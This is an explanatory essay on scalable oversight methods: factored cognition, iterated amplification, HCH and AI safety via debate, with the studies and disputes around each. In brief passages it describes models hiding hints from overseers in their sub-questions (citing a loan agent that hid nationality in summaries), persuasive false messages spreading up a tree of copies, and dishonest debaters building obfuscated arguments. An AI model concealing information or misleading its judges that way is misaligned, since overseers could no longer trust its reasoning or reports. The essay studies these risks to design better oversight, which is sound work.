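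Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes but works so fast that you see its answer at once. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, 10,101 people work on the question for a total of about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year, although each person thinks for at most fifteen minutes. Ought calls splitting thought into small, mostly independent tasks "factored cognition".

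No developer could pay 10,101 people per question, so the method needs a cheap substitute for most of them.

### How the loop works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out this loop.

1. A person receives a question and splits it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the whole question.
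4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, from the question alone.
5. The loop starts again with the improved model.

Steps 1 to 3 are amplification, and step 4 is distillation. To save the person time, a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine answers, then produces the examples that the main model trains on.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also train a fast network on a slow search, but the rules of Go determine who won. Amplification has no outside measure of success, so an answer can only be judged by how the person chose to split the question and combine the replies. It could therefore work for questions with no answer key, but a mistake in the person's approach could also go unnoticed.

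The second model imitates the person's steps, but the main model is trained only on questions and combined answers, so the loop doesn't teach it to reason in those steps. Christiano and colleagues expected it to solve problems in its own way, often treating them as a whole. Its reasoning could therefore be unsound even if every step that produced the training answers was sound. For this reason, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with added inspections, in which a person uses the model's help to examine the new model as it changes.

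### Two rounds on a transit plan

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Learning from results would be very slow, because each result takes about ten years to arrive.

Suppose a planner has to choose between a tram line and a bus network for the next thirty years, and the model starts out about as good as a person who has fifteen minutes to think. The planner asks four sub-questions. The figures are invented.

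| Sub-question | Model's answer in round 1 | Model's answer in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What will the tram cost? | $300 million, the price of one similar line | $490 million, with likely overruns and running costs |
| What will the buses cost? | $120 million, for vehicles and stops | $450 million, with drivers' pay and two replacement fleets |
| How many people will use the tram each day? | 40,000 | 40,000 |
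| How many people will use the buses each day? | 35,000 | 28,000, because a narrow bridge limits the busiest route |
| **Planner's combined answer** | Buses, at about $3,400 per daily passenger against $7,500 | Tram, at about $12,300 per daily passenger against $16,100 |

After round 1, the model learns to answer "buses" without any help. The training also has to cover the sub-questions, so another person splits the question about the cost of the buses into vehicles, drivers and replacements, and the model learns to give the answer that combines them. In round 2, the planner asks the same four questions and gets better replies, and the model learns to answer "tram".

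If the model learned perfectly and each person asked four sub-questions, the first combined answer would contain fifteen minutes of work from each of 5 people, and the second would contain the same from each of 21. Each further round roughly quadruples the total. The developer still pays for only one person and four model calls per question, because the model has learned to do the work of the lower levels.

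But 21 separate 15-minute sessions may not accomplish as much as one person thinking for five hours. For example, if the bridge is also too weak to carry a tram, a copy that is only estimating how many people will use the buses has no reason to mention it.

### A test on algorithms

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five tasks that a program could check, such as finding the shortest path through a network. In another task, a rule mapped each of 64 items to an item in the same set, and the model had to predict which item would result from applying the rule up to 63 times. A short program took the person's role. It split 12 applications of the rule, for example, into two groups of 6, split each of those into two groups of 3, and looked up the result of a single application directly.

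The model could therefore learn jumps of 2 or 3 with no help, then jumps of 4 to 7, and so on up to 63. Each level had to be very reliable before the next could work. If the model is right about short jumps 99% of the time, an answer that needs two of them is right about 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy falls to about 85% by the fifth level. EleutherAI, a research group, found a similar problem in language models, which made more mistakes on nested arithmetic as the nesting got deeper.

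The researchers compared the loop with supervised learning on the correct answers. The loop learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly, and needed about twice as much computation per question. It called the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers.

This is good evidence that the loop can be stable and that learning to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it. But no person did any of the splitting, so the results aren't evidence about human deliberation, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't compare the results with those of a person given more time. They used the correct answers instead, which are a stricter standard but exist only for tasks like these, where every part has an exact answer that doesn't depend on the rest.

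### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a related method on novels. They used GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) at once, while the books in their training set averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised the summaries in groups, repeating this until only one was left. The model's input also included as many of its earlier summaries as would fit, to help it follow the plot.

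People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. Each summary was a separate task, and no reward passed between summaries, a restriction MONA also uses. A preference between two summaries of a section is outcome feedback on that section, but for the whole book it works more like feedback on a step.

The main test compared the model directly with people who had much longer to do the whole task. It used 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, which took more than 12 hours on average, and spent over an hour writing a summary. They then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

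Many of the errors came from lost context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, as the wider chapter makes clear. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage". Later stages were unlikely to correct this, because both the model and the people rating it had only the summaries from the level below. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mysteries, where early details may matter only at the end, and with feelings that build up through hints too small for any chapter summary to include. The finished summaries often read like lists of events.

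Ratings for whole books were lower than for any of the individual tasks, as expected if errors build up. More training on the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the opening sections of books and the first round of combining did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team couldn't explain why.

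The study also found that, on single sections, a model trained on 10,000 human summaries and 10,000 human preferences between summaries did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 human summaries. People could give preferences about three times as fast as they could write summaries.

Wu and colleagues left out the final distillation, which would have trained one model to summarize a whole book directly. That model would have needed to process the whole book at once, which GPT-3 could not do.

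### People who saw only a fragment

From September to November 2018, Ought tested factored cognition by having people work on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each person had ten minutes before passing their code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The teams solved some puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone, so longer thought did better here too.

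Reading took up much of the time. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of failed attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes just to read. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software caused the poor results.

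A relay is also a weak test of amplification because it passes work along a line instead of splitting it up. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* treats the two separately. When work is split, one person can multiply 351 by 5,019 by asking others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then having someone add the results to 5,019. Nobody has to read a long document, but one wrong reply can make the final answer wrong unless the person who receives it is careful.

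In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

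| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. These figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the data. Under the rule that a step passed if the median judge gave it at least 75%, accuracy in the last row fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, including false claims.

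The difference between the last two rows isn't significant. This matters because amplification depends on deeper trees giving better answers.

Lost context caused errors here too. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this, such as a mention that one character was a college graduate, was spread across the review and didn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal. True claims failed for a similar reason, since a paragraph can make it clear that a critic liked a film even if no single sentence says so.

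Ought's experiment can't show how much the splitting reduced accuracy, because nobody measured how well ordinary judges would have done with the full review. The answer key did in a sense allow a comparison, since it came from people who had read the whole review. But the same expert chose the claim, decided whether it was true and wrote the argument for it.

### Models that split their own work

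Many AI systems now split work among several model calls, but a model usually decides how to split it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the pattern as decompose, recurse and aggregate, and applies it to tasks such as auditing a large codebase. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives one of the clearest tests. Its method stores a long text outside the model, and the model writes programs to search the text, cut it up and call other models on the pieces. In the table, GPT-5 splits the work and the smaller GPT-5-mini answers the lowest-level calls.

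| Set-up | Questions about code | Research over 1,000 documents | Nearly every line matters | Nearly every pair of lines matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text stored outside, no calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions because the documents didn't fit in its window of 272,000 tokens. In the first two columns, most of the gain came from storing the text outside the model. Splitting the work made a clear difference only when the answer depended on most of the text. The pairs test had just 20 questions. With another large model, Qwen3-Coder, one level of calls lowered the score on code from 66 to 56. All of the tests had known answers, and none compared the system with a person given more time.

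These systems mostly amplify without distilling. Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 selected records of a much larger model splitting up tasks, which raised its scores by a median of 28%. The small model learned to split tasks, but not to give the combined answer without splitting them. DeepSeek's proof checker, which learned from the combined verdicts of many earlier checks, is closer to the full loop of amplification and distillation, but most of those checks repeated the same question instead of dividing it up.

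*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides new evidence that hiding context can help models solve problems longer than those they were trained on. Two kinds of model were trained on the same worked problems. One was given the entire trace so far, and the other only the current sub-problem. On problems like those in training, the full-trace model needed more examples to match the other's accuracy. On problems only modestly longer, its accuracy collapsed, while the other model stayed accurate on much longer ones. The full trace had allowed shortcuts, such as copying an earlier result that happened to match the final answer in training.

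This is compatible with the trouble over *Pride and Prejudice*, because Yang and colleagues studied problems in which the right answer to each part depends only on how that part is worded. This is true of nested arithmetic but not of a marriage proposal. An earlier paper, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), proved that every computable problem can be split into parts that each need exponentially less text in view than one continuous trace would. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a person or a model could find that split.

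No published study seems to compare task splits written by people with splits optimised for good results. Wu and colleagues divided their books with a fixed program, and thought that a learned method might avoid some of the errors. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write sub-questions that guide another, but doesn't compare them with human ones. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2018 that with an outside measure of quality, a person wouldn't need to propose the split, because an AI could search for whatever worked best. That probably explains why developers whose tasks have checkable answers haven't collected many human splits.

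To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would train one copy of a model to imitate how people split questions into sub-questions, reward another copy for correct final answers, and test both on longer questions. People would also have to read the sub-questions and their answers, because a model rewarded only for the final result could learn to hide hints in its sub-questions, much as the loan agent hid nationality in its summaries.

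## Whether many short thoughts can equal one long one

Each round of iterated amplification adds another layer of short sessions that the person answering the question can draw on. If the model learned perfectly and the rounds never stopped, the result would be HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

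Christiano considered HCH his best way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems. HCH is close to the oracle *J* from the opening section, which answers as a person would after a few days with *J*'s help. Most people who discuss HCH give each copy less time, perhaps an hour or a day, and hope that the number of copies makes up for it.

The recursion has to end. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work. One fix is for Hugh to ask only questions easier than the one he received. In Ought's version, the first person has a budget of calls, and each person decides how much of their budget a copy may use. Without such a rule, HCH can have perverse fixed points like those of *J*, and Christiano thought someone would have to rule them out deliberately.

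Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano also defined versions for real learning systems. In one, an algorithm imitates a person by predicting what they would say after consulting the same algorithm. In another, a reinforcement learner looks for the answer that a person would grade most highly after consulting the learner. He guessed that the graded version could probably make full use of the underlying system's ability and that the imitating version probably couldn't.

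### Three ways to extend ten minutes

Suppose a city is willing to pay for a year's work on deciding whether to build a new airport. It could have one planner think for the whole year, or it could divide the 2,000 working hours into 12,000 ten-minute sessions. The sessions could form a chain, where each person reads the last person's notes, improves them and passes them on. They could also form a tree, as in HCH. If the planner at the top asks 22 sub-questions, and everyone on the next two levels does the same, the tree contains 11,155 people.

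| | Chain of notes | Tree of sub-questions | One person for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest that anyone thinks | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2,000 hours |
| What each person works from | The last person's notes | One sub-question, and the replies to their own | Everything they remember or wrote down |
| What tends to get lost | Anything that doesn't fit in the notes | Connections between distant branches | Details they forget |

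Reading is expensive in the chain. If it takes six of every ten minutes, the 12,000 people do only 800 hours of new work.

For the tree, Ought suggested pointers, which are labels that a person can open to see the text behind them. Someone estimating passenger numbers could have access to a whole library but open only the relevant pages. They could also open a record of the questions above theirs to see what the estimate is for. But pointers help only if the person suspects there is something to look for, whereas a planner who has spent the year on the airport may, without trying, remember in October something she read in March.

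### Whether HCH was meant to equal a year of thought

In one online discussion of HCH, a critic saw no reason to expect it to match a person thinking for a long time, since nobody in HCH thinks for long.

A supporter replied with the example of choosing where to buy a house. There might be hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods. One person with plenty of time could check the safety, price and walkability of every neighbourhood in turn. Many copies could check them all at once and pass their judgements up the tree. The example works well because these features can be judged separately, which is the assumption the critic doubted.

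Rohin Shah said the equivalence didn't need to be literally true. The safety argument requires a large team of non-expert copies to be about as capable as an expert, and he found it helpful to picture this as one person thinking for a long time. This claim is more modest than Christiano's original description of HCH as enlightened judgement.

In the airport example, a team could forecast traffic and costs as well as an expert but still reach a different verdict from the one the planner would reach after a year, because she might come to care about different things in that time. This is no problem if HCH is only a way to get expert work, but if it is meant to define her considered judgement, someone has to argue that the tree's verdict counts as that judgement. It might, since a year of working alone can also make a person tired or stubborn.

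### The case that short thoughts are enough

The most general argument uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads one symbol at a time from a tape, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one place. Given enough tape and time, it can do any computation that another computer can. Ought points out that people arranged in a chain or a tree could run a Turing machine if they had pointers, with each person doing a single step. If a year of human thought is a computation, some arrangement of ten-minute sessions could reproduce it.

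This result is weaker than it sounds. Someone would have to supply the program, and nobody has written one for a planner's mind. People doing one step per ten-minute session would also need about 19 million years to finish the trillion simple steps that an ordinary computer does in minutes. They would be following rules they didn't understand, so their good sense would have no effect on the answer.

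A more practical argument is that people can check work they could not have invented. Few people can spot the factors of 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check the answer. A tree could find the factors by having 24 copies each try a different prime up to 89. Shah thought that methods closer to brute force become much more feasible in very large trees. If each person asks two sub-questions, a hundred rounds of perfect amplification and distillation would approximate a tree of about 10³⁰ people.

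Even that number is too small to try every possibility. A 200-line proof with ten plausible choices for each line has 10²⁰⁰ candidates, so the copies still need good judgement about where to look.

### Ramanujan's flashes of insight

Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* questions whether written steps can supply that judgement. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for results that seemed to come to him suddenly. Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning is enough to verify these results, since later mathematicians have done so for most of them. But he knows of nobody since who has reasoned in Ramanujan's style, so he doubts that explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results.

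In a well-known story, Ramanujan is asked to find a house on a street numbered from 1 where the house numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, a fraction with other fractions nested in its denominator.

A reply to Zhu argued that this insight can be split up quite easily. If the house is number *k* in a street of *n* houses, the puzzle requires *k*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. This rearranges to

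(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*k*)² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, *x*² − 2*y*² = 1, which mathematicians solve with the continued fraction for √2. Its approximations include 17/12, which gives house 6 in a street of 8, and 577/408, which gives house 204 in a street of 288.

The reply estimated that an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation here within a minute. It also cited Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. Even Ramanujan's famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways was already in a notebook.

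This is a good answer to the claim that such insights can't be split. But Zhu was asking the harder question of whether HCH could understand everything that an AI theorem-prover with Ramanujan's style had worked out. Christiano had assumed that this would take only a fixed multiple of the prover's budget. A commenter objected that untangling an opaque algorithm could take far more. HCH could reject any reasoning it couldn't understand within its budget, but it would then lose the insights that were hardest to explain.

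### Skills that take months to build

A mathematician who spots Pell's equation in a minute has usually spent hundreds or thousands of hours on similar problems. *Intuition*, an essay from a series on factored cognition, bases a different objection on this experience. It points out that most thinking is hidden from the thinker. For example, people who see 8 × 5 think "forty" without noticing how they got there. The essay calls such steps primitives, mental operations that feel indivisible to the person using them. A chess professional has primitives for judging positions at a glance that a beginner lacks.

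People acquire many of their primitives through long practice. Someone who thinks about a subject for years will gain new ones, but a copy with ten minutes or a day to think will gain very few. The essay concludes that HCH could start with an expert, who already has a good stock of primitives, but couldn't expand that stock much.

Christiano was more optimistic. A commenter asked him what HCH could do if each person had one day and could consult ten copies, with ten levels in total, or about 1.1 billion people. Christiano guessed that they could roughly get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, although he said most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

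Iterated amplification partly avoids the problem because its copies are models that keep learning. After distillation, a model can immediately answer a question that once needed a whole tree, much like a person who has gained a new primitive. But the person at the top gains no new primitives from this. If the best argument about the airport depends on statistics that the planner has never studied, she has to trust the replies or ask for a version she can follow, which may leave out what made the argument good.

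### Yudkowsky's doubts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar difficulty in an exchange with Christiano. He imagined agents who live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and understand algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent a neural network training method that depends on advanced calculus. They might do it by blindly running a program that "understands" the calculus for them, but then their good intentions wouldn't control what the program did. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The man can't use the rules to order the meal he wants, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean.

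Christiano replied that a system doesn't become dangerous merely because its parts are limited. He thought the danger came from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hoped to combine weak agents without introducing that kind of optimisation. He agreed that if the agents did run such an optimiser, the original problem would remain.

Yudkowsky also thought that the lack of an outside measure of success would limit amplification. If a Go network plays a little better the longer it runs, but is trained without information about who won, training a copy to imitate longer and longer runs will stop helping once extra time no longer changes the network's moves. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

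Their other disagreement was about how closely a model has to imitate people. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought that imitating someone exactly could be harder than outperforming them. A rough imitation might differ from the original in ways nobody could detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic and planned to rely on stronger systems to inspect weaker ones.

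Christiano thought much of the dispute depended on whether difficult thinking can be split up, and he wanted to test this on simple tasks. Ought's experiments with relays and film reviews have so far supported Yudkowsky's side more, though both were small.

### The evidence from offices

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks we can already answer the question by looking at companies. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he argued that companies have strong financial reasons to split up mental work well but still do it badly. For example, a business owner knows what she needs from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects the two to write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. He doesn't blame bad motives, because he thinks most people in bureaucracies are trying to help.

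An engineer who agreed with him described designing complicated devices in teams of about ten. Everyone had to keep explaining their work to everyone else, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. The engineer thought the project would have collapsed if a hundred people had each worked on it for a tenth of the time.

The engineer's example is probably better evidence about HCH than the one about the owner and the lawyer, because those two start with different knowledge and copies of one person would not. The engineers struggled because nobody could tell in advance which parts of the problem would affect each other, and copies would have the same difficulty.

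Wei Dai, who has written a lot about Christiano's proposals, replied that economists usually explain waste in organisations by people's conflicting interests, and that copies of one person would mostly share the same interests. Shah added that a developer could design one elaborate way of working and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted Shah's point but thought that shared goals would help less than Dai expected.

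One reader supported Wentworth with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating which risks people could take. Then they switched to a fee of $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and the negotiations mostly stopped. They already trusted each other, but before the fee, nobody knew how much an outing was worth to somebody else. A tree of well-meaning copies would also need ways to communicate what matters.

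Wentworth also worried that the tree could select for persuasive messages, even if every copy was trying to help. Suppose a copy deep in the tree ignores its task and writes that the person asking the original question urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each level will pass it on, whether or not it is true. With billions of copies, a few such messages will probably appear by accident, and the most persuasive will be passed furthest up the tree.

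### How errors add up

Suppose an argument about the airport has 1,000 steps, and the conclusion is right only if every step is. If each person is right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

Repeating each step makes the whole chain much more reliable. If three people try a step and the majority decides, the step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, so all 1,000 steps succeed about 74% of the time. With five tries per step, they all succeed 99% of the time.

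The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent, but copies of one person will tend to make the same ones. If the planner wrongly believes that new airports always pay for themselves within ten years, every copy of her will believe it too, and a vote among them won't correct the error. The middle column below assumes that a tenth of the errors are shared in this way, so every copy is wrong on the same one step in 1,000.

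| Tries per step | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3, majority decides | 74% | 29% | 0.004% |
| 5, majority decides | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |

If a tenth of the errors are shared, no number of extra tries can raise the chance of success above 37%. DeepSeek's use of a single model to check proofs repeatedly has the same weakness.

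A mistake in a real argument often does less damage than this, because many steps have alternatives and a wrong result may look odd to whoever receives it. Ought suggested keeping every question open after someone has answered it, so that later people can improve the answer and mark everything that depended on it for review. Using several different people instead of copies would also reduce shared errors, but it would bring back some of the misunderstandings that Wentworth described. One person thinking for a year can make just as many mistakes and will also repeat their own misconceptions, but they are more likely to notice when a conclusion contradicts something they learned months earlier.

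### When an imitator can beat the people it copies

The copies considered so far have been at most as good as the person. A model that learns from many people could be better than any of them, and *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) works out several ways this can happen. It distinguishes four standards by whether the model's squared error is smaller than people's average squared error, the squared error of their average answer, that of the best person overall, or that of whoever is best on each question. Only a model that meets the last standard has knowledge that no person has.

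The simplest way to improve on people is to remove the noise in their answers. Suppose three people estimate a quantity that is really 100 and say 90, 100 and 125. Their squared errors are 100, 0 and 625, which average 242. A model trained to predict their average answer would say 105, and its squared error of 25 would be far below that average, though still worse than the error of the person who said 100.

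Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed a related effect in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model to imitate recorded chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. The improvement depended on low-temperature sampling, in which the model nearly always plays the move it assigns the highest probability. This works like a majority vote. If 60% of players would find the best move and the rest would make various mistakes, the model plays the best move almost every time. Low-temperature sampling can't remove mistakes that most players share. The model could outperform the players by being more consistent, without needing to find moves that none of them could have played.

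Pooling knowledge can lead to new conclusions. Cunningham gives an algebraic example, and a pump can illustrate the same point. With all its valves open, the pump delivers 8 litres a minute. Anna discovers that closing valve A lowers this to 4, and Ben discovers that closing valve B lowers it to 6. If the effects add up, a model trained on both their notes can work out that closing both valves leaves 2 litres a minute, which neither Anna nor Ben could have known alone. But either of them could have worked it out after reading the other's notes.

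The model also benefits because people mostly write about what they know, so it can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and about insects like an entomologist. Cunningham adds that it will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. If Anna and Ben had also written guesses about each other's valves, a model that averaged all their notes could have done worse than each of them did on their own valve.

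Two of Cunningham's other mechanisms could go further. People can often recognise quality that they can't produce, and a model trained on their ratings can search for outputs they would rate highly. He cites a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he warns that the human writers may have had different instructions. Such a model learns from ratings rather than by imitating people, but people still have to recognise its output as good.

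The other possibility is that a model generalises better than people do. If its training data included many astronomical observations, it might learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham suggested that it might answer "Where will Venus be on 16 June?" as the astronomers would, but make a better prediction when asked to continue a record of observations. However, it would have learned the cycle from records of what happened, which are closer to outcomes than to examples of human reasoning. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model generalising this way, and noted that many tests couldn't reveal one because they score answers against human ones.

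Speed is a different kind of advantage. A model that imitated the planner perfectly and worked a thousand times faster could give the city a year of her thinking in two hours, though it wouldn't reach any conclusion that she couldn't. But it would have to build on its own notes throughout, so it would face the same problem of accumulating mistakes as Centaur. Late in the equivalent of her year, its notes might look nothing like any she had written. Rewarding results can help to keep such long reasoning on course, as it did for R1-Zero, but the city has no known correct answer about the airport to reward the model for reaching.

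## Debate before a judge with little time

The city could reward a model for winning an argument about the airport, even though it has no correct answer to check the model against. In debate, two models argue before a human judge who knows less than they do, and the model that convinces the judge wins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped the judge would need to check only one line of an argument far too long to read.

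Two models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to attack the other's weakest claim. After training, a developer can ask a model for its answer without running the debate.

### One path through the argument

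Irving and colleagues give the example of two models, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. The debate ends when one model has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind.

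Neither model mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A full comparison would branch into every consideration and every reply to it, but a debate follows a single branch, chosen by two opponents looking for each other's mistakes. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer. All this depends on the proposal's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

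A counting problem shows how much a judge can settle by checking one line of an argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She also has to say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, she is claiming 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many. Bob disputes the count for the upper half, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to do some addition and one simple test instead of examining a million numbers.

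Irving and colleagues proved more generally that a judge who can only do quick calculations can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's length. With only one model giving answers, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge also has to look at very little of the debate. The number of places to check grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of checks.

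The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the last step. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and were unsure how well people would judge. They imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater, Alice, says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. The debate could narrow to a single inference, but the judge might never have seen its terms before. People also tend to reject sound arguments for conclusions they already disbelieve.

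### What the judge rewards

Debate mixes outcome and process supervision. The models get one verdict for the whole exchange, as in outcome supervision, but the judge reaches it by assessing their arguments instead of looking up the answer. Amplification gives feedback on each step. Irving and colleagues considered scoring each pair of statements separately, but they thought this might be much harder for the judge. In Go, for example, an amateur can easily see who won without knowing which moves were mistakes.

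A model can also win with an argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that even an honest debater may have to do this. If it relied on an intuition the judge doesn't share, it has to justify the intuition or build a longer argument that avoids it. Winning therefore shows that an answer can be defended against objections, but it is only weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

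### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the error, so he has to be able to count primes himself. The theorem assumes he has the computing power to do this, but real debaters may not.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people, mostly on physics questions. They found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics, such as making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant. For models, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about which part of the argument the debaters went on to examine.

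They had no solution for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. For example, a number may be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but saying which would require finding a factor, which neither debater can do.

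The physics debaters could build arguments like this in ordinary language. A dishonest debater picked a smaller claim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about a 50% chance of being true if their answer was wrong. They argued that the claim supported their answer, then defended the claim with another chosen the same way. After many rounds, they either had a true claim to defend or had introduced enough false ones to support almost anything.

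An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a flawed one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. If the argument is sound, all 20 steps will pass, but a dishonest opponent can still claim that there is probably a mistake elsewhere. In both cases, the judge will probably see 20 correct steps and a disagreement about how likely the rest are to contain an error.

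This limits how well debate can substitute for long study. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% sure of many more answers than they can support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check line by line. The experts' confidence may depend on concepts and instincts built up over years, which were also a problem for HCH. A planner who has spent a year working on the airport could be right and still be unable to win the debate.

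Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted when an argument is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They doubted that many important decisions could be justified by either kind of argument, and saw learning the human prior as a possible alternative.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that an honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the claims are to be true, separately and together. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until they reach a claim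 simple enough for a person to judge.

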